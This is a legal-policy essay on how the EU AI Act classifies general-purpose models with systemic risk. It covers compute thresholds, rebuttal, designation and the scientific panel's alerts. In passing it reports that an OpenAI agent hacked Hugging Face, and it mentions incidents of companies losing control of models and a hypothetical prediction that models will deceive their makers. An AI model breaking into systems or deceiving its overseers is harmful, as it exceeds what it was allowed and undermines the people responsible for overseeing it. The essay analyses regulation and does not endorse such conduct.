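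As of December 2026, the objection is weaker still, because an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face that summer, as Stan reported. A break-in by an AI agent is now a known type of event in the sense that the 2022 analysis proposed. But one such break-in falls far short of a significant impact on the Union market, so the case for treating this as a systemic risk still rests on the foreseeable effects of a larger or more damaging one. After the incident, a provider can no longer dismiss the scenario as speculation and has to consider how often it could happen and how bad it could get.

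A harm that nobody has yet described is not foreseeable, whichever date is used to judge it. Even the most advanced knowledge doesn't include it, and a provider can't assess a danger it can't identify. A provider that tested its model properly has therefore not breached the duty to assess if such a harm later occurs. It can still reduce the risk from unknown dangers by releasing the model gradually, monitoring how people use it and keeping the ability to withdraw it.

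A provider can quickly lose the excuse that a harm was unforeseen. If one of its own engineers describes the harm in an internal memo, the provider knows about it, even if nobody outside the company does. If an outsider publishes the idea, the provider should at least look into it. However, a description alone, such as one in a novel, does not make a harm reasonably foreseeable. There must also be some technical or scientific reason to think that the model could cause it.

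### Does the Act just make uncertainty permanent?

Samuel Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, rejects the idea that open terms like these can work so neatly. Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for not knowing what these models will do, and "institutionalises" that ignorance by making it a stable part of the law. Carey objects that the concept creates more uncertainty than it resolves, in a law that promises legal certainty. Carey does not, however, want the models to go unregulated.

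Carey argues that risk regulation relies on experts to identify dangers, but that the science of advanced models may not be mature enough for them to do so. Courts and regulators then have to choose which experts to believe and turn their claims into rules, and they can make mistakes in doing so. Carey's example is EU fisheries law, which regulated the mesh size of fishing nets on the theory that letting small fish escape would prevent overfishing. Scientists later questioned the practice because taking the largest fish also removed the genes for growing large.

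The Act leaves the content of systemic risk open, so developers end up deciding what counts, through their own assessments and their role in drafting the Code of Practice. Carey expects them to favour risks that engineers can measure, and points out that the Code's third draft moved risks to fundamental rights to a list that providers only had to consider. Carey also sees a gap in the Act's separation of models from the systems built on them, because a system can give people access to a dangerous model and still count as minimal risk, with hardly any duties of its own.

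Carey finds the category awkward. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on which Carey draws, similarly criticizes the rules for general-purpose models as inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach.

The best reply starts from Carey's own concession that detailed rules make it harder for regulators to adapt. The Act itself is an example, because the Commission proposed it before ChatGPT existed and negotiators had to add a set of rules for general-purpose models at a late stage. A closed list of harms would have given companies more certainty, but it would probably have aged just as badly. Because the uncertainty comes from the technology, a more precise definition would have hidden it without reducing it.

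An open standard can also become clearer with use. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* proposes a "virtuous loop" for the Digital Services Act, in which the Commission provides the procedure and civil society gradually refines the standards for systemic risks. Similarly, each round of model assessments under the AI Act could show what a competent provider can foresee, and the next round could start from there.

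This reply answers Carey's charge that the concept is empty. Carey writes that the Act's thresholds reveal nothing about what systemic risk is. That is true of a count of arithmetic operations, but recital 110 gives a long list of harms. The worry about who decides what is foreseeable is harder to answer. The loop depends on outsiders seeing the assessments and arguing about them, but Article 55(3) subjects whatever the authorities obtain under it to confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets. If most of the evidence stays between the provider and the AI Office, the companies that build the models will largely determine what counts as foreseeable.

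## How does the law decide that a model carries systemic risk?

A provider has to look for foreseeable harms only if its model is classified as having systemic risk under Article 51 of the Act. A model can be classified this way before anyone has foreseen a particular harm from it, because the test concerns what the model can do. In most cases, the evidence for that is the amount of computation used to train it.

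### High-impact capabilities and designation

Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, a model is classified as carrying systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The provider is supposed to recognise that its model qualifies and report it, without an authority having to decide first.

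Capabilities are hard to measure, so under Article 51(2) a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A model below that threshold can still qualify if someone shows that it performs as well as the leading models.

The Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk if it finds that the model matches the most advanced ones in capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after the scientific panel has sent it an alert.

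Lawmakers chose compute largely because it is known early. Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 111* acknowledges that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. The duties should apply before then. A company must reserve chips long before training ends, so it knows roughly how much compute a model will use before it knows what the model can do.

### Working out a model's training compute

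Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it learns from. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

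Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 five months later, after training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and only those active parameters count:

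6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 therefore used about a third of the threshold. Mistakenly multiplying by all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold. Far stronger models had replaced both examples by December 2026.

The rule of thumb covers the main training run. Recital 111 also counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, so a company close to the threshold can't rely on the formula alone. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an alternative estimate based on hardware, which essentially multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran.

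The same guidelines use a threshold a hundred times lower, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Meeting this lower threshold triggers the baseline duties of Article 53 but none of the systemic-risk duties.

### How many models are above the line

By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It thought another 22 were below that threshold but could not confidently rule them out. It did not count variants of the same base model separately.

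No equally careful count exists for December 2026, but the number must be considerably higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. Few of the 33 models were that large, so if the median projection is about right, adding the two figures gives at least 60 or so models now above the EU's threshold. The true number is probably well above that, because this sum leaves out every model released since mid-2025 that used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

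### Notifying the Commission

The European Commission's text of *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Under the second alternative, notification may be due before training has finished, as the law firm Orrick points out in *EU Commission* (2025). A company that sets aside chips in January for a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP knows then that the model will meet the condition, so it arguably has to notify in January even if the run lasts until May.

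artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Recital 112* explains why the Commission wants to know so early. It can anticipate which models are coming and start talking to their makers. This matters most for models whose makers plan to release them as open source, because safeguards are harder to add once anyone can download the model.

### Rebutting the presumption

A provider can argue in its notification that its model should not be classified as carrying systemic risk. It needs "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Since these arguments have to accompany the notification, the provider may be making them before the model is finished.

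According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission's guidelines allow a provider to support its rebuttal with benchmark results or scaling laws, which are statistical relationships that predict a model's performance from the size of its training run. The law firm DLA Piper adds, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), that the rebuttal must rest on the model's capabilities.

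A company that spent 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a model for a dozen smaller European languages would have a good case that the model does not carry systemic risk if it scored far below the leading models in science, coding and reasoning. The case would presumably fail for a model that equals the leading ones but refuses dangerous requests, because refusal is a safeguard and does not remove the underlying capability.

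The Commission's approach looks narrower than the wording of Article 52(2). The article lets a provider argue that its model presents no systemic risk "although it meets that requirement", and the requirement is to have high-impact capabilities. Read literally, this allows a provider to admit that its model is among the most capable in the world and still argue that it presents no systemic risk. The guidelines do not bind providers, so a provider could argue for this reading in court, and the wording would support it. The Commission could make the practical objection that a provider able to leave the class by asserting that its safeguards work would escape the duty to test them.

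If the provider's arguments are not good enough, the Commission must reject them and the model stays classified as carrying systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision, and the provider must carry out its duties in the meantime. A successful rebuttal may not be permanent, because the guidelines provide for a new notification if the facts change. Orrick notes that the provider bears the burden of rebuttal, so the model stays classified when the evidence about its capabilities is missing or ambiguous.

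### Does the law presume that these models are dangerous?

Article 51(2) presumes a fact about a model's capabilities, which the provider can disprove with test results. But lawmakers decided in advance that all highly capable models should count as presenting systemic risks, because, according to recital 111, these risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The Commission therefore doesn't need evidence that a particular model could hurt someone.

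Official documents describe this inconsistently. Recital 112 and the 2025 guidelines omit the intermediate step and describe models above the threshold as presumed to carry systemic risk. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) is more cautious, saying that the most advanced models "may pose" systemic risks.

The more cautious wording fits the consequences of classification better. Classification triggers the four duties of Article 55, but it does not ban a model or prescribe a particular safeguard, and the provider can release the model if a competent assessment finds little risk. Some building codes similarly require extra fire inspections for every tower above a certain height, even though the inspector may find nothing wrong.

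So the law presumes danger only in the weak sense that any frontier model could be dangerous enough to examine. It does not presume that the model will cause harm or that its risks are unacceptable. It reverses the burden of proof over who must investigate, which is a much smaller matter than whether a company may sell its product. A pesticide maker, by contrast, cannot sell its product if it fails to prove its case.

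### What the Commission needs for a designation

Annex XIII lists seven criteria for designation, and Prighter's *Annex XIII* includes the first four. DeepSeek-V3 is a useful test case because it falls below the compute threshold but was one of the strongest open models of its time.

| Criterion | Evidence | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Technical documentation | 671 billion, more than Llama 3.1 405B |
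| Quality or size of the training data | For example, a count of tokens | 14.8 trillion tokens, close to Llama's total |
| Training compute | FLOP, or estimates of cost, time or energy | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold |
| Types of input and output | Whether the model handles text, images or special data such as biological sequences, and how it compares with the best models of that type | Text only |
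| Benchmarks and evaluations | Range of tasks, ability to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Comparable to leading closed models at release, by DeepSeek's account; far behind by December 2026 |
| Reach in the EU market | Business users, with high impact presumed from 10,000 registered ones in the EU | Hard to count, because companies can download the model without registering |
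| Registered end users | User numbers | DeepSeek's free chatbot became popular worldwide in early 2025 |

None of this is evidence of harm. The criterion on evaluations comes closest, because a model that acts autonomously and has access to tools can do more damage than one that only answers questions. The mention of biological sequences also suggests a specific concern. But the Commission could designate a model without any incident or any experiment showing that the model helps people do something dangerous.

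The recitals, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, call for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. The Act does not weight them, so the Commission has a good deal of discretion. A large model with extensive training data and many users could qualify even if its compute was modest.

On these criteria, the Commission would have had a reasonable case for designating DeepSeek-V3 in early 2025. The model's size, training data, test results and popularity favoured designation, and only its compute and its restriction to text weighed against it. DeepSeek might also have had to notify the Commission itself, if the model matched the most advanced ones. But Chapter V did not apply until August 2025. By December 2026 the case was weak, because the model's capabilities were far behind those of the most advanced models and the Commission would have had to rely mainly on the model's reach.

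A company could challenge its designation in the EU courts, and the Commission might struggle to defend the designation using the criteria alone. Article 52(4) is about models "presenting systemic risks", and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes a significant impact on the Union market. A judge might therefore want some explanation of how the model's capabilities could lead to such an impact, which parameter counts and user numbers alone don't provide. The explanation could be simple, because the Council had to prove little about virginiamycin in *Pfizer*, and recital 110 already provides much of it for a frontier model.

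### Getting a designation reviewed

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation from six months after the decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but doesn't have to reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

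The most obvious new reason is that other companies' models have improved. A model that matched the leaders in January may be mediocre by the following winter, although its user numbers could still justify keeping it in the class. Under EU law, authorities should review precautionary measures as evidence arrives. Article 52(5) partly provides for this, but the provider has to start the review, and the designation never expires by itself.

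The article also covers only designated models. A provider whose model entered the class through the compute threshold can object when it notifies the Commission, but the Act gives it no comparable right to object again once the model is outdated. This gap affects far more companies than designation does.

### What the Commission had decided by December 2026

By early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model under Article 52 or published a list of models with systemic risk. Article 52(6) requires it to publish this list and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission must have a working list of some kind, because Mätzler reported that its information requests of 24 August included extra questions for the providers of such models.

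There is no public record of a successful rebuttal either, but that is weaker evidence, because Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to announce that it has accepted a provider's arguments. It would just leave the model off the list.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, alongside its designation of Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms (Stanciuc 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The ChatGPT decision concerns a service with many users and has no bearing on whether the models behind it carry systemic risk under the AI Act.

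The lack of designations is not very surprising, because the best-known developers train their leading models with far more than 10^25 FLOP, which already puts those models in the class. Designation matters mainly for models that reach similar capabilities with less compute, and for providers that should have notified the Commission but didn't.

### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the most suitable metric available for deciding which models deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, companies can calculate it early, and outsiders can in principle verify it. But they call it an imperfect proxy for risk and warn regulators against choosing safeguards based on compute alone.

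*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains why compute is a weaker guide to risk than capabilities are. Capabilities are an imperfect guide because the danger also depends on who uses the model and what protections surround it, and compute is only an imperfect guide to capabilities. The paper concludes that regulators should not use compute to decide whether a company may go ahead with a risky activity, and it praises the EU for mostly avoiding this.

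This defence works because the Act uses 10^25 FLOP as a reason to start testing a model, not to ban it. A rough correlation between compute and danger is enough to justify testing, though it would be very weak evidence for a ban. The correlation still has to be reasonable, and two technical changes have weakened it.

#### Reasoning at run time

Newer models often work through a problem at length before they answer, which takes many more operations and can improve the answer considerably. These operations do not count as training compute because they happen when somebody uses the model. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ a lot in what they can do.

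Epoch AI ran into this difficulty when estimating the training compute of secretive companies' models from their benchmark scores. It did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because the relationship between scores and training compute may be different for them. It also judged that smaller reasoning models, including o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

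The compute threshold probably catches the flagship reasoning models of 2025, but it is less likely to catch small ones. The usual argument is that the strongest reasoning models start from a large base model, and Epoch AI placed o1 and o3 above the threshold partly for that reason. Training a model to reason also uses compute, which recital 111 counts. For small reasoning models, the Commission would have to rely on the provider's honesty about capabilities or on designation.

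#### Cheaper training

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Training DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek reported that the model outperformed other open models. As such methods spread, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models.

The largest training runs keep growing, so the threshold also catches models that are no longer remarkable. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model in 2023, used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Two years later, xAI's Grok-3 used about 4.6 × 10^26, which is 46 times the EU's threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model just above the threshold in 2026 probably falls far short of them. artificialintelligenceact.eu makes this criticism and warns that hundreds of models could exceed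 the threshold within a few years.

### Should the Commission raise the threshold?

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a legal measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has the original figure of 10^25.

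In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year, or tenfold in about 18 months. The Commission would have to raise the threshold tenfold just as often to keep it at the same fraction of the largest run's compute.

A higher threshold would also miss more of the models that are highly capable despite being trained with less compute. If the Commission had raised it to 10^26 in mid-2025, many ordinary models would have been released from the presumption, but so would GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 × 10^25. No single threshold can account for both the growth of training runs, which favours a higher number, and improvements in efficiency, which favour a lower one.

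Heim and Koessler suggest updating the threshold and adding other metrics. The Act already lets the Commission supplement the benchmarks and indicators used to judge capabilities. A benchmark would deal with efficient models and reasoning models more directly than any compute threshold could. But a company can only run a benchmark after training, and could train a model to do badly on it. artificialintelligenceact.eu also recommends that the Commission update the threshold, and that it create a fast and reliable procedure for contesting the presumption.

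That procedure seems more urgent than raising the threshold. A provider whose model is wrongly caught has to spend money on tests and paperwork, which is a real burden for a smaller company such as the French developer Mistral AI, whose Mistral Large was barely above the threshold at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But if the threshold misses a model it should have caught, nobody may examine that model properly until the Commission happens to notice. A fairly low threshold with an easy way to exempt models it wrongly catches would handle both errors better than a high one.

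Any threshold also depends on honest figures from providers. In November 2026 several organisations, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, told EU leaders in a letter that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, such as those about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Outsiders can't yet estimate a model's training compute reliably. Epoch AI had high-precision estimates for only nine of its 33 models, and its estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Using benchmark scores, it estimated that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The known figure is 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. The Commission is better placed because it can demand a provider's records, but it still needs people who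 can check whether those records are accurate.

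## What does the scientific panel need before it can raise an alert?

A provider can understate its training compute, and a model can be dangerous in ways that compute doesn't measure. The scientific panel is partly there to notice such cases. It can warn the AI Office about a particular model by sending a qualified alert. More than half of the experts must agree to the alert, and they must give reasons, but they don't have to prove that the model is dangerous.

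### Who sits on the panel

Article 68 of the Act requires members of the scientific panel to have scientific or technical expertise in AI and to be independent of providers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 68*). The panel alerts the AI Office to "possible systemic risks", advises on which models belong in the systemic-risk class, and helps develop methods for evaluating models.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. If suitable candidates apply, each member state gets one to three experts, as do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these 30 countries.

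In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) criticised the national quotas. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the Act's negotiations, doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would all have an expert in the most advanced models, and wanted the Commission to pick people with experience testing such models from outside the companies that develop them.

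Judging by the Commission's list of members, the quotas seem to have done less damage than Zenner feared. All 27 member states have an expert, but 11 of the 60 members come from outside the 30 countries, one short of the maximum. They include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. Most members work at universities, and the panel's specialisms include offensive hacking, misuse and measuring compute.

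During their term, panel members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish a declaration of interests that covers close family. The rule does not exclude former employees, and it is unclear whether it covers a member whose employer has the contract with a provider. This matters because organisations that test models for the big companies often know the most about them. Zenner considers such ties acceptable as long as enough members have none. This is probably right, since a panel without any such experience would struggle to recognise a dangerous result.

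### How an alert comes about

Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office. The Commission pays them only for tasks that the Office has requested, so work on an alert they start themselves is unpaid.

At least a simple majority of the members must then vote for the alert. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, however many members take part. The panel's rules of procedure have to cover voting by silence, in which members who don't object count as agreeing. If the panel uses that method for alerts, 31 votes will be much easier to get.

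The European Commission's *Article 90* requires an alert to name the provider's point of contact, describe the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and add any other information the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered itself. The article doesn't require a particular kind of evidence, such as an experiment or an estimate of probability.

The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. It decides whether to request information from the provider, evaluate the model or request corrective measures, and it must inform the AI Board before taking any of these steps. If it decides to take none of them, it closes the alert. Otherwise, the panel's secretariat appoints a rapporteur (the expert who leads a task) and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission.

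The AI Office can delay its deadline by asking the panel for additional information before it decides, because the alert does not count as complete until the panel has supplied it. The implementing regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for company information, but not when it closes an alert. This is odd, because ignoring a warning about a dangerous model is surely the more serious decision.

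### How a risk can be both suspected and concrete

Article 90(1)(a) allows the panel to raise an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The suspected risk must be concrete, but the panel doesn't have to be sure that the model poses it, just as a detective can suspect a particular person of a particular burglary without being able to prove it.

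EU competition law already combines the two requirements in this way. The Commission can inspect a company's offices without proof of a cartel, but it needs reasonable grounds to suspect one. In *Nexans* (T-135/09), decided in 2012, the General Court found that the Commission had such grounds for high-voltage underwater and underground cables, but had ordered an inspection covering every kind of electric cable. The court annulled the order for the other cables because the Commission could not use a suspicion about some products to search for evidence about others.

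For AI, this would mean that an alert has to identify a model, a harm and some plausible connection between them. springlex.netlify.app's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* inserts the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm, into the article. So the panel should address both, but it can do so in words rather than numbers. The phrase "at Union level" presumably excludes a harm that would stay within one town or one company.

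Suppose university biologists give a newly released model to 15 students and a search engine to another 15, and the students with the model write much better plans for growing a dangerous virus. The study is small, nobody has repeated it, and someone with a good plan is still far from producing a virus. But it should be enough for an alert, because the biologists tested a named model for a specific danger and found some evidence of it. The panel could probably also rely on results from a closely related model, as the EU institutions relied on research into other antibiotics when they banned bacitracin zinc.

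A paper predicting that AI models will deceive their makers by 2030 would not be enough for an alert, even if all 60 panel members found it convincing, because it identifies no model on the market and contains nothing the AI Office could check. The panel could still raise the subject in its general advice, since its role under Article 68 goes beyond alerts and covers "possible" systemic risks. But Article 68 also requires alerts to follow Article 90, so an alert still needs a concrete risk.

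This standard is lower than the one for requesting mitigation measures, which the Commission can do only after an evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern", according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. The standard for an alert is also close to the minimum in *Pfizer*. An alert restricts nobody, so it would make little sense to require more evidence for an alert than for a ban on an antibiotic.

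#### A protein model as a test case

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, examine ESM3, a protein-design model that many people would want the panel to look at. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version. The researchers divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation.

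The paper describes these judgements as subjective and cites other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger. It reports no experiment in which anyone used ESM3 to get closer to a weapon. The risk is identifiable, but the reason to suspect it is weak. In a case like this, the panel would do better to look for test results before it votes.

Better evidence might not help the panel, though, because Article 90 covers only general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines reserve that label for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. ESM3 does neither, so Qureshi and colleagues conclude that it seems to escape meaningful regulation under the Act. But they argue that the Act is more ambiguous than the guidelines, and its criteria for designation mention biological sequences.

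One of their arguments needs correcting. They give the training compute of the smallest version as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the 10^23 that the guidelines treat as a sign of a general-purpose model. But by the usual rule of thumb, training its 1.4 billion parameters on the 771 billion tokens they report would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available to the public only through the company's filtered service. So the version they are worried about probably fails the compute test as well as the language test.

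### Evidence that a model belongs in the class

Under the other ground, Article 90(1)(b), the panel can raise an alert without suspecting harm. It needs reason to suspect that a model "meets the conditions referred to in Article 51", which in practice means the model has high-impact capabilities or exceeds the compute threshold.

Here the panel can often work from public information. If a company publishes its model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can quickly estimate the compute. If it publishes neither, the experts can run benchmarks on the released model and compare the scores with those of leading models. Such estimates can be wrong, as Epoch AI's was for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B. But an expert with only that figure would still have had reason to suspect that the model was over the threshold. The AI Office could then have asked Alibaba for the real figure and closed the alert.

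The wording is slightly circular, because one of the conditions in Article 51 is that the Commission has already designated the model. Recital 163 avoids the problem by referring to criteria that "would lead to" classification. The panel can therefore point out a model that deserves designation before the Commission has considered it.

### Which kind of alert leads to designation?

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 52(4) refers only to an alert under Article 90(1), point (a), the ground about concrete risk. It does not mention point (b), the ground about classification, although one would expect an alert on that ground to lead to a decision on classification.

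The simplest explanation is a drafting mistake. Article 51 refers to designation after an alert without limiting it to one ground, and ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 113 Subsequent classificaton of AI models with systemic risk* describes alerts as a way of finding models that "should possibly be classified". The Act contains at least one similar error. The European Commission's *Article 91* cites Article 68(2) for the panel's tasks, but they are in Article 68(3), which the implementing regulation cites correctly.

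*Article 68h* records the version of Article 90 that member states' representatives endorsed in February 2024, which already had the two grounds in their present order. If the order is a mistake, it predates the renumbering of the final text.

The reference could also be deliberate. Article 52(1) separately lets the Commission designate a model that presents systemic risks if it learns of the model without having been notified. An alert under point (b) could lead to that decision, leaving Article 52(4) for models below the usual thresholds that pose a concrete danger. This reading would fit the argument in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) that high-impact capabilities are not enough for classification and that a model must also present systemic risk as the Act defines it.

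On this reading, the panel would have to show signs of a concrete danger to start a procedure that the Commission then decides on criteria unrelated to that danger. That would be awkward, so a mistake in the text seems more likely.

The practical effect is small either way, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative. If it agrees with an alert under point (b), it can adopt the panel's evidence as its own. A provider might argue in court that the wrong kind of alert prompted the decision, but a carefully drafted decision would not depend on the alert. The panel can also cite both grounds when it has evidence for both.

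The panel's choice of ground for an alert matters more for testing. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert under point (a). The reference to point (a) makes sense here, but this power covers only models already in the systemic-risk class. If the panel warns about a model outside that class, the Commission must first designate it or find another reason to test it, such as a suspected breach of the provider's ordinary duties.

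The implementing regulation requires the AI Office to close an alert unless it launches an information request, an evaluation or a request for measures. Designation is not on that list. On a literal reading, the AI Office would have to close the alert even if it agreed with the panel that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class and designated it the same day.

### What the panel can find out for itself

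Panel members can read published research, test any publicly available model, and analyse open models in detail. They can also hold a hearing with outside experts and companies if at least three members request it and the chair and secretariat agree. The conclusions of a hearing must be public, so hearings are poorly suited to discussing trade secrets.

None of this tells them much about a model that a company has not released, or about an incident the company has kept to itself. For that they need the provider's records, and they can't demand these directly. They have to persuade the Commission to do so, in several steps:

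1. A rapporteur, whom the Commission or the secretariat has appointed for the task, drafts the request.
2. At least a third of the panel, or 20 of the 60 members, authorises it.
3. The rapporteur shows that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary.
4. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account.
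5. The Commission may then send the request to the provider, which risks a fine if it supplies incorrect or misleading information.

The third step is the hardest because an outsider who has never seen a company's internal test results has to explain why they are indispensable, and can easily ask for the wrong document. The first step could also be an obstacle, because panel members can start an alert themselves but cannot appoint their own rapporteur. If the Commission is slow to appoint one, the panel has to rely on public information for any alert it began on its own initiative.

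If a request for documents succeeds, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see them, for a limited time and under confidentiality rules. If they conclude that the model is dangerous, the other 57 members must vote on an alert without having read the main evidence for it. These restrictions are understandable, since 60 people in more than 30 countries can't easily keep a secret. But they make the majority vote a weaker check than it appears, because most members will be deciding whether to trust the judgment of three colleagues.

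The panel depends heavily on what companies disclose, especially for models that are not yet public and for harms that only the provider can observe, such as misuse that shows up in its users' conversations. The panel relies much less on disclosure for open models, and its first well-founded alert could easily concern one of those.

### How EU food and chemicals law does it

EU law has long separated the scientists who assess a risk from the officials who decide what to do about it. After the mad cow disease scandals, the 2002 general food law (Regulation 178/2002) created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which took over the work of committees like the one in *Pfizer*. EFSA assesses whether a pesticide residue or a food additive is safe, and the Commission then decides, usually together with the member states. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has a similar role under the 2006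 REACH regulation. When the EU considers restricting a chemical, ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment normally has nine months to give its opinion.

Like these bodies, the AI Act's panel is made up of independent experts who declare their interests, can raise a subject without being asked, and leave the final decision to the Commission. EFSA also has a duty to look for emerging risks, which is the nearest equivalent to an alert. It sends its findings to the European Parliament and the member states as well as the Commission, whereas the panel sends its alerts only to the AI Office.

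The scientific panel differs from EFSA and ECHA more than it resembles them. EFSA and ECHA are separate agencies, each with several hundred staff who can search the literature and check a company's statistics. The panel's members have other jobs, and their secretariat comes from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The panel therefore relies on the Commission for administrative support, even though it is supposed to advise the Commission independently.

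EFSA and ECHA also start with far more data. A company that wants approval for a pesticide must submit studies of its effects, and since 2021 it has had to notify EFSA of the relevant studies it commissions, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result. Under REACH, a manufacturer may not sell a chemical that requires registration without supplying data on it. A model provider also has to test its product and keep records, but it doesn't send them to the panel, and it can release the model without waiting for anyone's opinion.

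The Commission can also disregard the panel more easily than it can disregard ECHA. If it proposes a chemical restriction that departs from ECHA's opinion, it must attach a detailed explanation. The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to consult the panel before it designates a model or orders a company to act, let alone to explain a disagreement. The rule in *Pfizer* that authorities should normally consult the competent scientific committee partly makes up for this. A Commission order based on the panel's written analysis would be considerably easier to defend than one based on the AI Office's work alone.

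An alert therefore requires less than a risk assessment by EFSA, which has to work through the evidence and say how safe a product is. The panel only has to explain why the AI Office should look more closely. It would be unreasonable to expect more from part-time experts with limited access, but somebody still has to assess the risk, and under the AI Act that is mainly the provider.

### The first six months

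The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), ten months after Article 68 began to apply. The panel's power to issue alerts began on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 90*), so by early December it had held that power for only four months.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed incidents in which companies had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build more capable AI. The panel then contributed questions to the Commission's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

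The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's 23 November meeting, its first in person. The AI Office reported on its enforcement. The experts, who were evidently still deciding what to work on, discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas: evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

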